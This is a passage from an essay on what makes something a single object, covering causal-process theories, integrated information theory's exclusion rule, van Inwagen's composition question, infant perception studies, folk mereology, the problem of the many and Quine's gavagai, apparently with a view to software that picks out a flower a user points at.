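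The philosopher Phil Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In his version, a causal process is the history of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. A rolling ball's history qualifies because the ball has momentum, whereas a shadow has only a shape, a position and a speed. Salmon adopted a similar theory but required the object to *transmit* the quantity from each moment to the next. Dowe replied in *Causality and Conserved Quantities* that possession is enough.

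Christopher Hitchcock tested this idea with a shadow moving over an electrically charged plate. Every patch in shadow has charge, so the shadow might seem to have it too. Salmon and Dowe both answer that the charge belongs to the plate. One could still define an object as whichever patch is in shadow at each moment. Salmon says such an object doesn't transmit charge, because the charge in a region would otherwise rise as the shadow passed over it. Dowe says the changing series of patches isn't an object.

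Dowe's answer assumes that we already know what makes an object the same over time, so his theory can't also explain it. The theory doesn't pick out objects at a single time either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any gerrymandered thing counts as an object as long as its parts don't switch from moment to moment. Half a cup plus some air has mass and momentum, and so do two clocks in different houses. Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory in effect reduces to claims about what would have happened if things had been different. On that reading, the mark theory is closer to the push test than to a separate account of what exists.

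### Integrated information and the winning set

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness, but it starts from the general claim that to exist physically is to affect things and be affected by them. It also has a rule for deciding which units form one entity, based on a competition between candidate sets of units rather than a threshold for cohesion.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, apply the rule to networks of units that change state in discrete steps. They assume that an experimenter could set the network to any state and record the probability of each next state. To score a candidate set of units, they:

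- hold every unit outside the set fixed in its present state
- find the past and future states of the set that its present state specifies most strongly
- cut the set into parts, replacing the influences across the cut with random noise
- measure how much the cut weakens the link from present to future, and from past to present

On the future side, the loss is:

loss = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability that the present state leads to the specified future state, and p_cut is the same probability after the cut. If a cut lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, the loss is 1. The set's score, φₛ, is the loss at its weakest cut, using the smaller of the losses for the past and the future. To find the weakest cut, Albantakis and colleagues divide each loss by the largest loss possible for that cut, so that the search doesn't always split off a single unit.

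Two clocks that don't influence each other score zero as a pair, however well they agree, because cutting them apart changes no probabilities. A radio-controlled clock and the transmitter that sets it also score zero, because the theory requires every part to influence the rest and be influenced by it, and the clock doesn't affect the transmitter.

The set with the highest score becomes a "complex", and the rule excludes every set that overlaps it. In one example with three units, A and B together score 0.17, all three score 0.13 and A alone scores 0.06, so A and B form a complex, and neither A alone nor the trio exists as a separate entity. The procedure then repeats on the remaining units. *System Integrated Information* (2022) applies it to a network of eight units, which divides into groups of five, one and two.

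A larger set doesn't always score higher, because adding units lets a set differ further from chance but also spreads its influence over more possible states. A weak link between two strongly connected groups, which IIT researchers call a fault line, lowers the score of the combined group. The same comparison of scores is supposed to determine the size of the units, whether atoms, molecules or neurons, and the length of the time steps.

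### What the maximum does to tables and stones

According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), the rule divides any collection of units completely into complexes that don't overlap, some very large and others negligibly small. The rule is much more selective than Markov blankets, but it conflicts with how people talk about objects, because if a flower is a complex, its petals and the plant it grows on are not.

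According to IIT's proponents, tables and stones don't win the competition. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes rocks, cars and even human bodies as collections of much smaller entities that "hang together tightly". On this view, these collections exist only relative to a conscious observer who can perceive and handle them, while the smaller entities and the observer's consciousness exist in their own right.

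In the theory, a stone can still be a *relative* maximum of φₛ. Presumably, it scores higher than the same stone with a corner missing or a layer of air added, although its smallest parts score higher still. Relative maxima suit an account of everyday objects better than the absolute maximum does, because they can contain one another, as a flower contains petals. But to use them, we have to say which changes to a boundary count as small, a question the absolute maximum was meant to avoid. Wentworth's locally minimal boundaries also left this question open.

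Nobody can check any of this for a stone by direct calculation. A set of ten units can be divided into parts in 115,974 ways, and a set of twenty in more than 5 × 10¹³, without counting the choice of direction in which to cut each influence. The search also has to cover every candidate set and every possible size of unit. Albantakis and colleagues work only with very simple simulated networks.

A defender can answer that a rule may determine which objects exist even if nobody can calculate the result. A proof can also sometimes replace the search. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) proves that some systems satisfy all of IIT's requirements, including exclusion, with arbitrarily large integrated information. But a person recognises a stone in a fraction of a second, so people can't be finding stones by this procedure. The code in the garden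 task couldn't use it either.

Ties cause a different problem. Suppose three identical units are connected in the same way, each pair scores 0.20 and the trio scores 0.10. The three pairs tie, and each overlaps the other two. Albantakis and colleagues' rule then selects the next best set that is not tied with another, which is the trio. The trio therefore exists although it scores less than the pairs it excludes, which fits badly with the theory's principle that what exists is what exists the most. If one connection were slightly stronger, so that its pair scored 0.2001, that pair would exist instead of the trio.

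Exact ties probably almost never occur among real things, but near-ties should be common in a crystal made of repeated units, and there the winner would depend on differences far too small to measure. The score also depends on the present state of the units, so a different set might win a moment later even if all the connections stayed the same. People don't think of a stone's boundary as changing this way.

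Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, examines the objection that being a maximum isn't a property a thing has by itself. In the three-unit example, strengthening the links to C until the trio scored 0.20 would stop A and B from being a complex, even if they and the connection between them stayed the same. This is awkward for a theory of consciousness, because whether you are conscious doesn't seem to depend on your surroundings. Mørch argues that IIT isn't the only theory with this problem. The problem is less serious for cups, but it would still be odd if gluing a cup firmly to a tray stopped it from being an object.

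### Two people whose hands are stuck together

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, asked what you would have to do to some separate things to make them compose a further thing. He called this the Special Composition Question and tested four increasingly strong answers on people:

| Answer | Test case |
|---|---|
| Contact | Two people shake hands |
| Fastening | Their fingers become paralysed, so nobody can pull them apart without injuring them |
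| Cohesion | One of them had covered his hand in instant glue |
| Fusion | A surgeon joins twin sisters at the wrist so perfectly that no boundary remains |

In his view, none of these cases creates a new object made of two people. He says the paralysed fingers only make existing things harder to rearrange.

Causal cohesion correctly implies that two people shaking hands are not a single object, because if one steps back, their hands separate and the other stays put. The case is harder if their fingers become paralysed and they can't let go, because a strong enough pull on one person drags the other along. By that test the pair is a single object, contrary to van Inwagen's verdict.

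A defender can reply that cohesion comes in degrees. Like the two rooms in the heat example, the two people have strong connections inside each body and a weak one between them. Either person can nod, sit down or bend a knee without moving the other much. When a nut is screwed onto a bolt, though, most pushes on either one move both.

But a person's own body is also flexible. You can wave your hand without moving your hips, so a threshold strict enough to separate the two people might also divide each of them at the joints. The defender can point to other kinds of influence, such as blood and nerve signals, which link a hand to its owner but not to the person it is stuck to. This works for the paralysed fingers and the glue, but less well for the twins if the surgeon has also joined their blood vessels and nerves. Even then, the connections through one wrist are arguably few compared with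 those inside each twin, and IIT's search for the weakest cut would probably separate the sisters at the wrist.

Some counterexamples don't involve people. Course notes from the University of Colorado list a tangle of coat hangers, chewing gum stuck to a shoe and a dog that stands in wet cement until the cement dries. The gum is especially difficult for cohesion because it may hold as firmly as the glued heel, and both move with the shoe, but people regard only the heel as part of the shoe. The forces between the parts don't explain this difference.

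Van Inwagen admits that his verdicts rest on intuition. He calls his rejection of contact as a criterion a basic conviction and says he knows of nothing more plausible from which to derive it. Many philosophers hold instead that any things at all compose something, including two people who have never met. Someone trying to get the stuck pair through a narrow door would also have good reason to treat them as a single thing.

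Van Inwagen left the question open in 1987. According to Sider (1993), in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*, he answered in 1990 that several things compose something only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view there are flowers but no cups or stones. IIT's proponents have a different reason for denying that stones exist in their own right, and they deny it of living bodies too.

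### Heaps, liquids and scattered things

Pulling a brick from the middle of a stack may make others fall, but most pushes move only one or two bricks. Van Inwagen contrasts a watch, which you can toss about, with a house of toy blocks, which you can't. A heap of sand is even looser, yet people refer to it, walk round it and ask someone to move it. A defender of cohesion could say that "heap" names a collection, like "crowd", but they would probably call a sandcastle an object, even though it is just a heap of sand with a little water added.

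Liquids are only partly cohesive. If you push a finger into a bowl of water, the water flows round it, whereas pushing one end of a stick moves the whole stick. If you move the bowl, all the water goes with it, but only because the bowl contains it. A drop on a leaf holds together without a container, so it qualifies as an object under the push test more readily than the water in the bowl, which seems right because people count drops and measure water.

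Whether parts move together depends on the timescale as well as the force. Pitch shatters when you hit it with a hammer, but if you leave it in a funnel for years, it drips. A lump of pitch is as much a solid object as a stone over a second, but over a century it is a liquid.

Some objects have parts that don't touch. A lecture handout from the University of Warwick's *PH251 Metaphysics Week 8* mentions the particles of an atom and the land of the state of Michigan, which water divides in two. The atom supports cohesion over contact, because its particles are strongly bound across the gaps between them. Michigan doesn't, because the rock that connects its two parts beneath the lakes is no more solid than the rock that connects it to Ohio. If cohesion picks out anything here, it is a much larger piece of the earth's crust.

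### Choosing a force and a timescale

Each of these verdicts depends on how hard someone pushes, for how long, and how closely the other parts must follow. Van Inwagen met this problem when he tried to define two things as fastened if only a few of the possible ways of applying force would separate them. But there are infinitely many ways to unscrew a nut from a bolt, and in the standard mathematical sense they are as numerous as all the ways of applying force. "Only a few" therefore requires a rule about which forces count for more. One natural rule favors the forces that people and the weather usually exert, but it would make the definition depend on human interests.

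The best reply is that the exact choice of timescale or threshold often makes no difference. In the heat example, the two rooms are distinct units at times 2, 5 and 10 because the two rates differ by a factor of about 50. Similarly, the force needed to slide a cup across a table is far too weak to break it, so any threshold between the sliding force and the breaking force gives the same object. The china and the table determine the size of this gap, whatever threshold we choose.

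But wide gaps can exist at several levels. The forces that hold an atomic nucleus together are much stronger than those between the atoms of the china, which are much stronger than the friction between the cup and the table. Whether we get nuclei or cups depends on which gap we put the threshold in. Simon would accept both, since he expected complex systems to consist of parts within parts, but code that must return one object would still need a way to determine which level the user meant.

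Other things have no wide gap. As a sandcastle dries, a light touch first dislodges single grains, then small lumps, then a whole tower. At each stage, a slightly stronger or weaker push would divide it differently.

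## How the criteria fare against the objects people recognise

So far, most of the judgements about what counts as one thing have come from philosophers. Psychologists have tested what infants and ordinary adults treat as a single object, and their results are a better standard for judging the criteria.

### A rod behind a block

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-old infants a rod that slid from side to side behind a wooden block, with only its two ends visible. Adults see one rod in such a display, and they wanted to know whether infants do too.

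Infants gradually lose interest in a display they see repeatedly, but usually look longer at something new. Each infant watched the rod and block until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then removed the block and showed, in turn, a complete rod and two rod pieces with a 10 cm gap where the block had been. An infant who had perceived one rod behind the block should find the two pieces more surprising.

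Kellman and Spelke compared four versions of the first display, with 16 infants each. The table gives the number of seconds by which looking time rose when the infants first saw each test display:

| What moved at first | Complete rod | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The rod | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| The rod and the block together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| The block | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Only infants who had watched the rod move behind a stationary block reacted much more strongly to the two pieces. A control group that had seen the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still looked at both test displays about equally, so infants don't simply prefer broken rods.

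Colour and shape mattered little. Infants didn't seem to see the ends of the stationary rod as connected, even though they matched and lined up. A stationary triangle gave the same result. But when a black rod above the block and a speckled red shape below it moved together, infants again reacted more strongly to the separated version (19.6 seconds against 5.4).

Elizabeth Spelke later proposed several principles by which infants perceive objects. Under cohesion, the parts of an object stay connected as it moves. Under boundedness, no connected surface runs from one object to another. Under continuity, an object follows an unbroken path through space and time.

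Spelke's cohesion resembles causal cohesion, but the infants relied on common motion and never pushed anything. Common motion is evidence of a causal connection, but it can be misleading. For half of the infants in the first experiment, the "rod" behind the block was two separate pieces moving together. Synchronised clocks could mislead an observer in the same way.

The second row of the table fits causal cohesion better. Kellman and Spelke suggest that when the rod and block moved together, infants may have seen all of it as one object. On this interpretation, seeing one object depends on whether the parts move together *and* separately from their surroundings, which is the same comparison that causal cohesion makes.

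Later experiments narrowed down the kind of motion that infants use. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth and vertical translation*, found the same effect when the rod moved up and down or towards and away from the infant. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the object itself had to move, not just its image on the infant's eye. Infants therefore seem to track how surfaces move in three-dimensional space, which is closer to a physical criterion than to a rule about images.

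Slater and colleagues (1996) found that newborns respond to the moving rod as if it were two pieces. According to Johnson and colleagues, the earliest evidence that infants see a single object comes at two to four months. This challenges Kellman and Spelke's idea that infants might not need to learn what an object is, although the change could result from the development of the visual system rather than from learning. The experiments used rigid objects, so they reveal little about how infants perceive a wave.

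### Objects and stuff in different languages

Causal cohesion also separates solid things from stuff such as water, and young children seem to make a similar distinction. In 1991, Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Spelke taught American two-year-olds invented names for things the children had never seen. If the thing was solid, such as a pipe fitting, the children applied its name to something of the same shape in a different material. If it was a soft substance, such as hair gel arranged in a shape, they applied the name to other portions of the substance, whatever their shape.

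English grammar marks this distinction, since people say "a cup" but "some water". Japanese nouns don't divide in this way. In a 1997 study by Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner, English and Japanese speakers both named complicated objects, such as a lemon squeezer, by shape. For simple solids, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, English speakers still preferred shape, but Japanese speakers did not.

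In 2009, Peggy Li, Yarrow Dunham and Carey replicated the difference and extended it to Mandarin. The difference disappeared in an experiment where participants didn't have to interpret a noun. They concluded that language affects what people expect a new word to mean, rather than whether they see an object or a portion of stuff.

Wentworth claimed, without citing evidence, that different cultures mostly recognise similar objects. The lemon squeezer supports this claim, but the wax is a partial exception. The wax is also a problem for causal cohesion, because a lump of wax moves as one piece when pushed, just as a lemon squeezer does. The relevant difference seems to be that the squeezer's shape is clearly not an accident, which can't be discovered by pushing it.

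### Learning units from statistics

Lengyel, Žalalytė and colleagues (2019), in *Unimodal statistical learning produces multimodal object-like representations*, tested whether people could learn units without seeing a boundary around them. They secretly grouped 12 abstract shapes into six pairs, and the two shapes in a pair always appeared together in the same arrangement. Each scene contained three pairs packed closely together with equal spacing between shapes, so a single scene did not show which shapes were paired. Twenty adults watched 444 scenes for 0.7 seconds each.

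The pairs stand out clearly on information-theoretic measures. Each shape appeared in half of the scenes, so its presence carries 1 bit of information, all of which it shares with its partner. Shapes from different pairs share less than 0.06 bits, a figure we can calculate from how the scenes were generated. Whether a pair is present is also an exact natural latent over its two shapes, because it can be determined from either shape and accounts for all the information the two shapes share.

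The participants learned many of the pairs. When they chose between a real pair and a new combination of the same shapes, they called the real pair more familiar 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Lengyel and colleagues then asked participants to pull apart a block of four shapes using two robotic handles. Virtual clamps held the block together, so participants never found out whether they had pulled hard enough. If they thought of the pairs as objects, they should have pulled harder when the split would break pairs than when it would separate one pair from another. They did, but the effect was weak. The average correlation between their force and the correct force was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who recognised the pairs better also tended to pull more accurately.

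A second experiment, with 20 different people, reversed the direction. All the pairs now appeared together equally often, but some took more force to pull apart. After handling them, participants judged the tightly bound pairs more familiar 60% of the time. Lengyel and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for this effect as weak, perhaps because the visual statistics gave people no reason to prefer these pairs.

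Conscious knowledge of the pairs doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers questioned 23 participants from both experiments afterwards. These participants' scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.84, and it was still 0.69 after controlling for how many pairs each person could identify.

These experiments are good evidence that information alone can lead people to expect physical cohesion. Lengyel and colleagues suggest that Spelke's principles may be sufficient but not necessary for perceiving an object, because they may be special cases of a more general sensitivity to statistical regularity.

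But the experiments don't show that statistical boundaries are enough to produce ordinary objects. Each shape had a visible outline, so participants only had to group parts that the researchers had already separated. In the first experiment, they had also practised pulling apart coloured rectangles, which taught them that breaking an object takes more force than separating two objects. Knives and forks appear together very often, but nobody expects to have to break them apart. Lengyel and colleagues accept that a statistical unit may have to pass further tests, such as cohesion, before people think of it as a real object.

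### Does a whole need a purpose?

A knife, a fork and a plate form a table setting, even though they aren't attached. Rose and Schaffer (2017), in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, use this example to propose that people count parts as a whole partly because they serve a purpose together. They tested the idea with short stories in which two characters disagreed about whether some things had formed a new object. Participants chose a number from 1 (no new object) to 7 (a new object).

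One story was based on van Inwagen's handshake. In the basic version, two politicians shake hands, and in the other they also pose for a sculptor while doing so. The average answers for this and three other stories were:

| Story | No purpose | With a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people shake hands, or also model for a sculpture | 2.48 | 4.86 |
| Someone joins two unfamiliar "gollywags", or also uses them as a back support | 3.85 | 5.15 |
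| Someone glues two mice together, or also finds that they detect explosives better | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| An avalanche scatters rocks on a lawn, or the owner also decides that they look beautiful there | 3.05 | 5.05 |

When the owner of the lawn arranged the rocks himself, the average rose to 5.84. In another story, a man tied two ropes together to drag a water heater out of his yard. If the heater moved, 63% of participants said he had made a single object, compared with 36% if it didn't.

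These findings fit poorly with causal cohesion as a criterion. Whether the gollywags were glued or merely touching made no detectable difference, although glue greatly affects what happens when you push one. People also accepted the scattered rocks as a whole once they had a use, even though the rocks didn't touch.

Rose and Schaffer also tested the view that any things at all compose something. One character explained that the two politicians had always made up a larger object, even before they met, though people never talk about it. Participants still tended to disagree. A criterion that accepts every region with a Markov blanket would have the same difficulty.

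Korman and Carmichael (2017), in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, doubt that people's answers reveal a belief about purposes. They suggest that people may instead be responding to someone's intention to make a particular kind of thing. A child who stacks her stuffed toys into an "animal pyramid" has made something, even if she says it isn't for anything.

They also question the method. In the handshake story with a purpose, over half the participants gave answers from 3 to 5, which may reflect confusion. The narrator called the politicians "a model", which might have encouraged people to count them as one thing. The stories leave people free to imagine very different scenes. Two mice that work well together probably run side by side, whereas in the basic story one might be stuck to the other's belly by its tail.

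This last objection could rescue causal cohesion, because participants may have pictured the useful things as better connected. *Against Teleological Essentialism* (2021) similarly argues that people may treat the purpose of a kind of thing, such as bees, as evidence of its underlying nature rather than as that nature itself. People could likewise take a purpose as evidence that some parts hold together. This wouldn't explain the rocks on the lawn, though, since everyone knows that they are separate.

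The rocks are also a problem for explaining these judgements by creative intentions, because people accepted them as a whole even when the owner left them where they had fallen. Rose, in *Mentalizing Objects*, adds that purpose affects judgements even when nobody is present to intend anything. In his examples, people were more likely to say that a cloud forest or a cave survived a change if it still supported the animals or ecosystem that depended on it. But these examples concern whether a thing survives a change, not whether parts form a whole, so they answer Korman and Carmichael only indirectly.

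Korman and Carmichael recommend showing people pictures and testing man-made objects that have no purpose, like the animal pyramid. These would be better tests than more stories of the same kind.

Purpose also changes how people judge the ship of Theseus. In *Persistence through function preservation*, Rose (2014) found that people were divided over which ship was the original when the story didn't say how well either ship worked. When only one ship worked properly, they tended to choose that one. The amount of internal structure each ship preserves doesn't explain this change.

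It is also hard to find an object's purpose by examining it. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe told 800 adults about objects such as metal tubes designed as drinking straws but now used by a whole town as wind chimes. On a scale from 0 to 7, agreement that the objects were *for* their new use averaged 4.36, compared with 3.88 for the original use. When asked what explained the objects' features, people favoured the original use. If purpose helps to determine what counts as one object, a criterion would have to include information about the surrounding community as well as the object itself.

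People also group separate parts for reasons other than purpose. In *Part-whole effects in visual number estimation*, Guan, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2026) briefly showed people displays of separate puzzle pieces and asked which display had more pieces. In four experiments, displays seemed to contain fewer pieces when pairs of pieces could fit together. The effect persisted even after people were trained to count individual pieces. So the visual system responds to a whole that the parts could form, even though they don't touch or move together.

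### Eight cases

The Markov blanket and redundancy criteria hardly distinguish between these eight things that people refer to in everyday life, because all eight have Markov blankets and can leave many records in light, maps or memories. Integrated information is impossible to calculate for any of them.

The first column of verdicts in the table therefore uses Beck and Ramstead's parsimony rule for moving blankets. An asterisk marks a verdict taken from a source. The others are new applications of the rules or descriptions of ordinary usage, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

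| Case | Simplest moving blanket | Least leaked information | Natural latent over the parts | Causal cohesion | Ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Probably | Yes* | Partial, through DNA and position | Yes | One object |
| Wave | Yes, but not with fixed parts* | Doubtful if smooth | Partial, through speed and direction | Partial, as neighbouring water drives it | One wave |
| Shadow | Probably, if light is measured | No, the ground stays behind | Weak | No* | One shadow |
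| Hole in a wall | Doubtful | No, the air keeps no detail | Its outline, from the rim | Only the wall coheres | Not an ordinary object* |
| Archipelago | Each island | Yes, but so does any group of islands | Weak | No | One group |
| Two-piece swimsuit | Each piece, or the wearer with both | Yes, but so does each piece | The fabric | Not unless worn | One swimsuit |
| Heap of sand | Possibly | Until someone shovels it | Weak | Weak | A collection* |
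| Country | Unlikely for the land | No better than a shifted border | Its laws and currency | Through institutions, not land | One country |

The verdicts taken from sources are Wentworth's on the flower, Beck and Ramstead's on fixed parts, and Salmon and Dowe's on shadows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) contrasts holes with dogs and tables. Rose and Schaffer quote the philosopher Alvin Goldman as saying that we regard a pile of leaves as a collection because it lacks cohesion, and the same should apply to sand.

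The flower does well on every criterion, but this is only weak evidence for them because several were designed with things like it in mind. Shadows and holes are better tests. If "object" means a solid body, causal cohesion correctly excludes them. But people can point to a shadow, count the holes in a wall and follow either over time, so a program that had to find everything people refer to would need another rule for them.

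Purpose explains why people count a two-piece swimsuit as one object more easily than any of the physical criteria do. The two pieces can lie in different drawers, and when someone wears them, they move with the wearer as much as with each other. The fabric is a natural latent over the pieces, but also over every other garment cut from the same cloth. The pieces belong together because people design, sell and wear them as a set. Purpose can also include too much, since a towel and sunscreen serve a day at the beach too.

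A country has a natural latent for a different reason. In almost any town, you can often tell which country you are in from a coin, a road sign or a police uniform. This information is highly redundant and changes abruptly at the border, even where the soil and rock are the same on both sides. A redundancy criterion could therefore locate the border quite precisely, but only because people first agreed where to put it and then made the coins and signs to match.

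## What fixes reference when several candidates remain

A criterion can give good results for flowers and cups and still accept many boundaries in the same place. Yet someone who says "this flower" seems to be talking about one thing. The other candidates may differ from it by a few cells, consist of exactly the same matter, or be things of another sort that are present whenever a flower is.

### A million flowers in one pot

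Suppose 20 cells on the surface of a potted flower are working loose, and neither biology nor English usage settles whether each one is still part of the flower. A boundary could include any combination of the 20, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 collections of cells are equally good candidates for being the flower. If they all count as flowers, the pot contains over a million flowers, but if each is ruled out because the others are equally good candidates, the pot contains none.

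This is the problem of the many, which Peter Unger introduced in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, P. T. Geach published a similar puzzle the same year, and philosophers still haven't agreed whether the solution should come from metaphysics, logic or the philosophy of language.

David Lewis's *Many, but almost one* (1999) discusses Geach's version of the problem, in which a cat called Tibbles has 1,000 loose hairs. Some philosophers say that the cat is a further thing constituted by the collections of matter, or that it is a vague object with no exact boundary. Lewis objects that each collection has the size and shape of a cat and purrs when you pat it, so it is hard to deny that it is a cat too. In the flower's case, adding a further object would only raise the total to 1,048,577.

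Lewis accepts two other solutions. One is semantic indecision: people never decided which collection a word like "flower" applies to. Usually they don't need to. If you say that a famous architect designed Fred's house, and he also designed the attached garage, it doesn't matter whether "house" includes the garage. On this view, a sentence counts as true if it is true under every way of making the missing decision. "There is one flower in the pot" is true because each way picks exactly one collection. "The flower includes loose cell number 7" is true under 524,288 ways and false under the other 524,288, so it is neither true nor false. It is also true that something in the pot is the flower, though there is no collection of which this is true, a consequence Lewis admits is peculiar.

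The other solution counts the candidates as almost one. Things can overlap to any degree, from conjoined twins who share only a finger to two cats that differ by a hair. Any two candidates for the flower differ by at most 20 cells, which is about one in 700 million if the flower has 14 billion. So even if they are all flowers, "there is one flower" is almost true, and true enough for most conversations. This doesn't work for Fred's house, because the house with the garage and the house without it differ too much. Lewis therefore keeps both solutions and chooses between them according to context.

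Information-theoretic criteria could try to single out one candidate instead. Wentworth's complexity penalty helps a little, because it takes 20 bits to specify an arbitrary combination of the loose cells but only a bit or so to specify "all" or "none". But those two candidates remain, and the information they leak may differ by only a tiny fraction of a bit. Even if one scored better by 0.001 bits, it would be strange to conclude that people had been referring to it all along. As Lewis says, no secret fact could settle the question, because speakers never decided how the answer should depend on secret facts.

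Semantic indecision is good enough for the garden task. The code can list the 20 cells as borderline, and its picture of the flower will look the same whichever of those cells it includes.

### A statue and its clay

Candidates can also coincide completely for a while. Suppose a sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday, shapes it into a statue on Tuesday and squashes it on Friday. The clay exists before and after the statue. On Wednesday, though, the statue and the clay contain the same particles, so no outline drawn that day can separate them.

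Lewis deals with such cases by treating objects as extended in time as well as space. The statue and the clay share part of their histories, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Philosophers who think an object is wholly present at every moment it exists can't give this explanation, and may have to accept that two objects can be in the same place at the same time.

Even if the statue and the clay begin and end together, a further puzzle remains: the sculptor could have made the statue from different clay, but the lump could not have been a different lump. Lewis answers that what could have been true of a thing depends partly on how we refer to it. Calling it a statue brings different possibilities to mind than calling it a piece of clay, so both claims can be correct.

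Information-theoretic criteria can distinguish the two histories, though not always in the way people would. Suppose the lump has 60 hidden bits of mineral composition, which survive the squashing, and 40 hidden bits of internal arrangement, which don't. If everything outside the boundary counts as far away, a boundary that ends on Friday leaks at least the 60 bits, because the squashed lump still has the same composition, while a boundary that follows the lump keeps them inside. Wentworth's criterion therefore favours the clay, although a visitor to the sculptor's studio would probably be referring to the statue.

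With natural latents, whether you track the statue or the clay depends on which days you compare. Wednesday and Thursday have both the statue's shape and the clay's composition in common, while Wednesday and Saturday have only the composition in common. Causal cohesion can't separate the statue from the clay on Wednesday, because pushing the statue is pushing the clay.

### Pointing at a rabbit

In W. V. Quine's best-known example, from 1960, a linguist is learning an unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as the translation. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage (a brief stretch of a rabbit's life), an undetached rabbit part, and a portion of the rabbit fusion (the single scattered object made up of all rabbits). You can't point at one of these without pointing at the others.

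Asking questions doesn't obviously help. The linguist could point at the head and then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. But the phrase the linguist takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as", and then the answer would be yes even if "gavagai" meant an undetached part of the animal. A translator can keep any of the candidate meanings by adjusting the translations of other words.

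Bare Markov blankets exclude none of these rivals, because every set of variables has one. The other criteria do better, as this new application of them shows:

| Rival to the rabbit | Leaked information | Natural latents | Causal cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-minute stage | Excludes it | Don't exclude it | Excludes it only if the test outlasts the minute |
| The undetached front half | Excludes it only if the halves share enough hidden detail | Don't exclude it | Excludes it |
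| The fusion of all rabbits | Excludes it only with a complexity penalty | Don't exclude it | Excludes it |

The stage leaks a lot of information because the rabbit's internal structure lasts longer than the minute. If the rabbit were like the toy object with 100 internal bits and 3 surface bits, a boundary that ended after a minute would leak 103 bits. The front half fails the push test because pushing it also moves the back half, and the fusion fails because pushing one rabbit doesn't move the others.

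Natural latents do worst at choosing between the candidates because they are variables, and the rival candidates correspond to the same variable. "There is a rabbit here" is true in exactly the situations where "there is an undetached rabbit part here" is true. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorems guarantee that Alice can work out the value of her latent from Bob's, but this would hold even if Alice were thinking of rabbits and Bob of rabbit parts.

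Leaked information and cohesion together favour whole rabbits, but this doesn't refute Quine, because people also have words for things that make poor objects. English has "ear" for an undetached part and "childhood" for a stage. To conclude that "gavagai" means "rabbit", you need the further premise that words tend to refer to good objects.

### From a rough gesture to a stable boundary

The user's outline in *Pointing to a Flower* only has to show roughly where to look, because the program can move the outline to the closest locally minimal boundary.

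A small example shows how much error this can correct. Suppose the stable boundaries are a petal of 2 cm³, the whole flower of 20 cm³ and the whole plant of 200 cm³. The user's outline takes in the flower plus 5 cm³ of air. We can measure how far it is from each candidate by the volume that lies inside one but not the other:

petal: 25 − 2 = 23 cm³
flower: 25 − 20 = 5 cm³
plant: 180 + 5 = 185 cm³

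The program correctly chooses the flower. But if the user carelessly outlines only two petals, with a total volume of 4 cm³, the distance is 2 cm³ to a single petal and 16 cm³ to the flower, so the program returns one petal. A pointing finger is less informative than either outline because it doesn't indicate a size.

The statue and the clay are both at zero distance from a perfect outline drawn on Wednesday. A second outline, drawn around the squashed lump on Saturday, would rule out the statue. Similarly, in *Historical–causal theories*, Devitt (1998) describes his view that many perceptual encounters, rather than a single naming ceremony, tie a name to its bearer. More outlines can separate any two candidates whose boundaries eventually differ, but they can't settle whether a word applies to rabbits or to their undetached parts, because an outline around a rabbit always encloses those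 parts too.

#### Which kind of thing?

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny popularised a general version of this difficulty, called the qua problem after the Latin for "as". It arises for causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to whatever stood in the right causal relation to the people who introduced it. When somebody first names an elephant, the animal is also a mammal, grey and loud, so the theory has to explain why the word refers to it *as* an elephant.

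Papic (2024) explains in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* that the problem arises at three points. In the example of a cat, the speaker could be naming an individual or a property. If it is an individual, it could be the cat, the cat without its hair, or a short stretch of the cat's life. If it is a property, it could be any of the many the cat has.

Papic is responding to Max Deutsch, who thinks that causation itself determines which kind of thing a word refers to. If you pour hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, the heat broke it, not the acidity, because cold acid would not have broken it and an equally hot liquid without acid would have. Deutsch argues that, similarly, being an elephant caused the naming and being loud did not.

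Papic replies that causation rarely singles out one property. The beaker also broke because of its shape and the thickness of its glass. This doesn't matter when we explain a breakage, which can have many causes, but a word needs a single referent. Every link between the elephant and the speaker's words contributed to the naming, and so did the speaker's intentions. This objection is convincing, and it applies to the push test too. Knowing which things a gesture is causally connected to doesn't establish which of them the speaker meant.

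Devitt and Sterelny therefore adopted a hybrid theory, in which the speaker also has a rough description in mind, such as "a kind of animal". The description doesn't have to identify the referent by itself, because causal contact helps to pick it out. But hybrid theories bring back a problem that causal theories avoided, because people can name things they are badly wrong about. Someone could name the platypus while believing that it wasn't a mammal.

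In the garden, the word "flower" serves as the description. A program that understood the word would already have much of what the task was supposed to provide, but it may need very little help. If the criterion leaves eight stable boundaries that fit the outline, the user can choose between them by answering three yes-or-no questions, whereas choosing an arbitrary collection from 14 billion cells would take 14 billion questions. The program could ask by showing pictures of what each candidate will look like tomorrow, so it wouldn't need the word.

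### Putnam's objection and eligible referents

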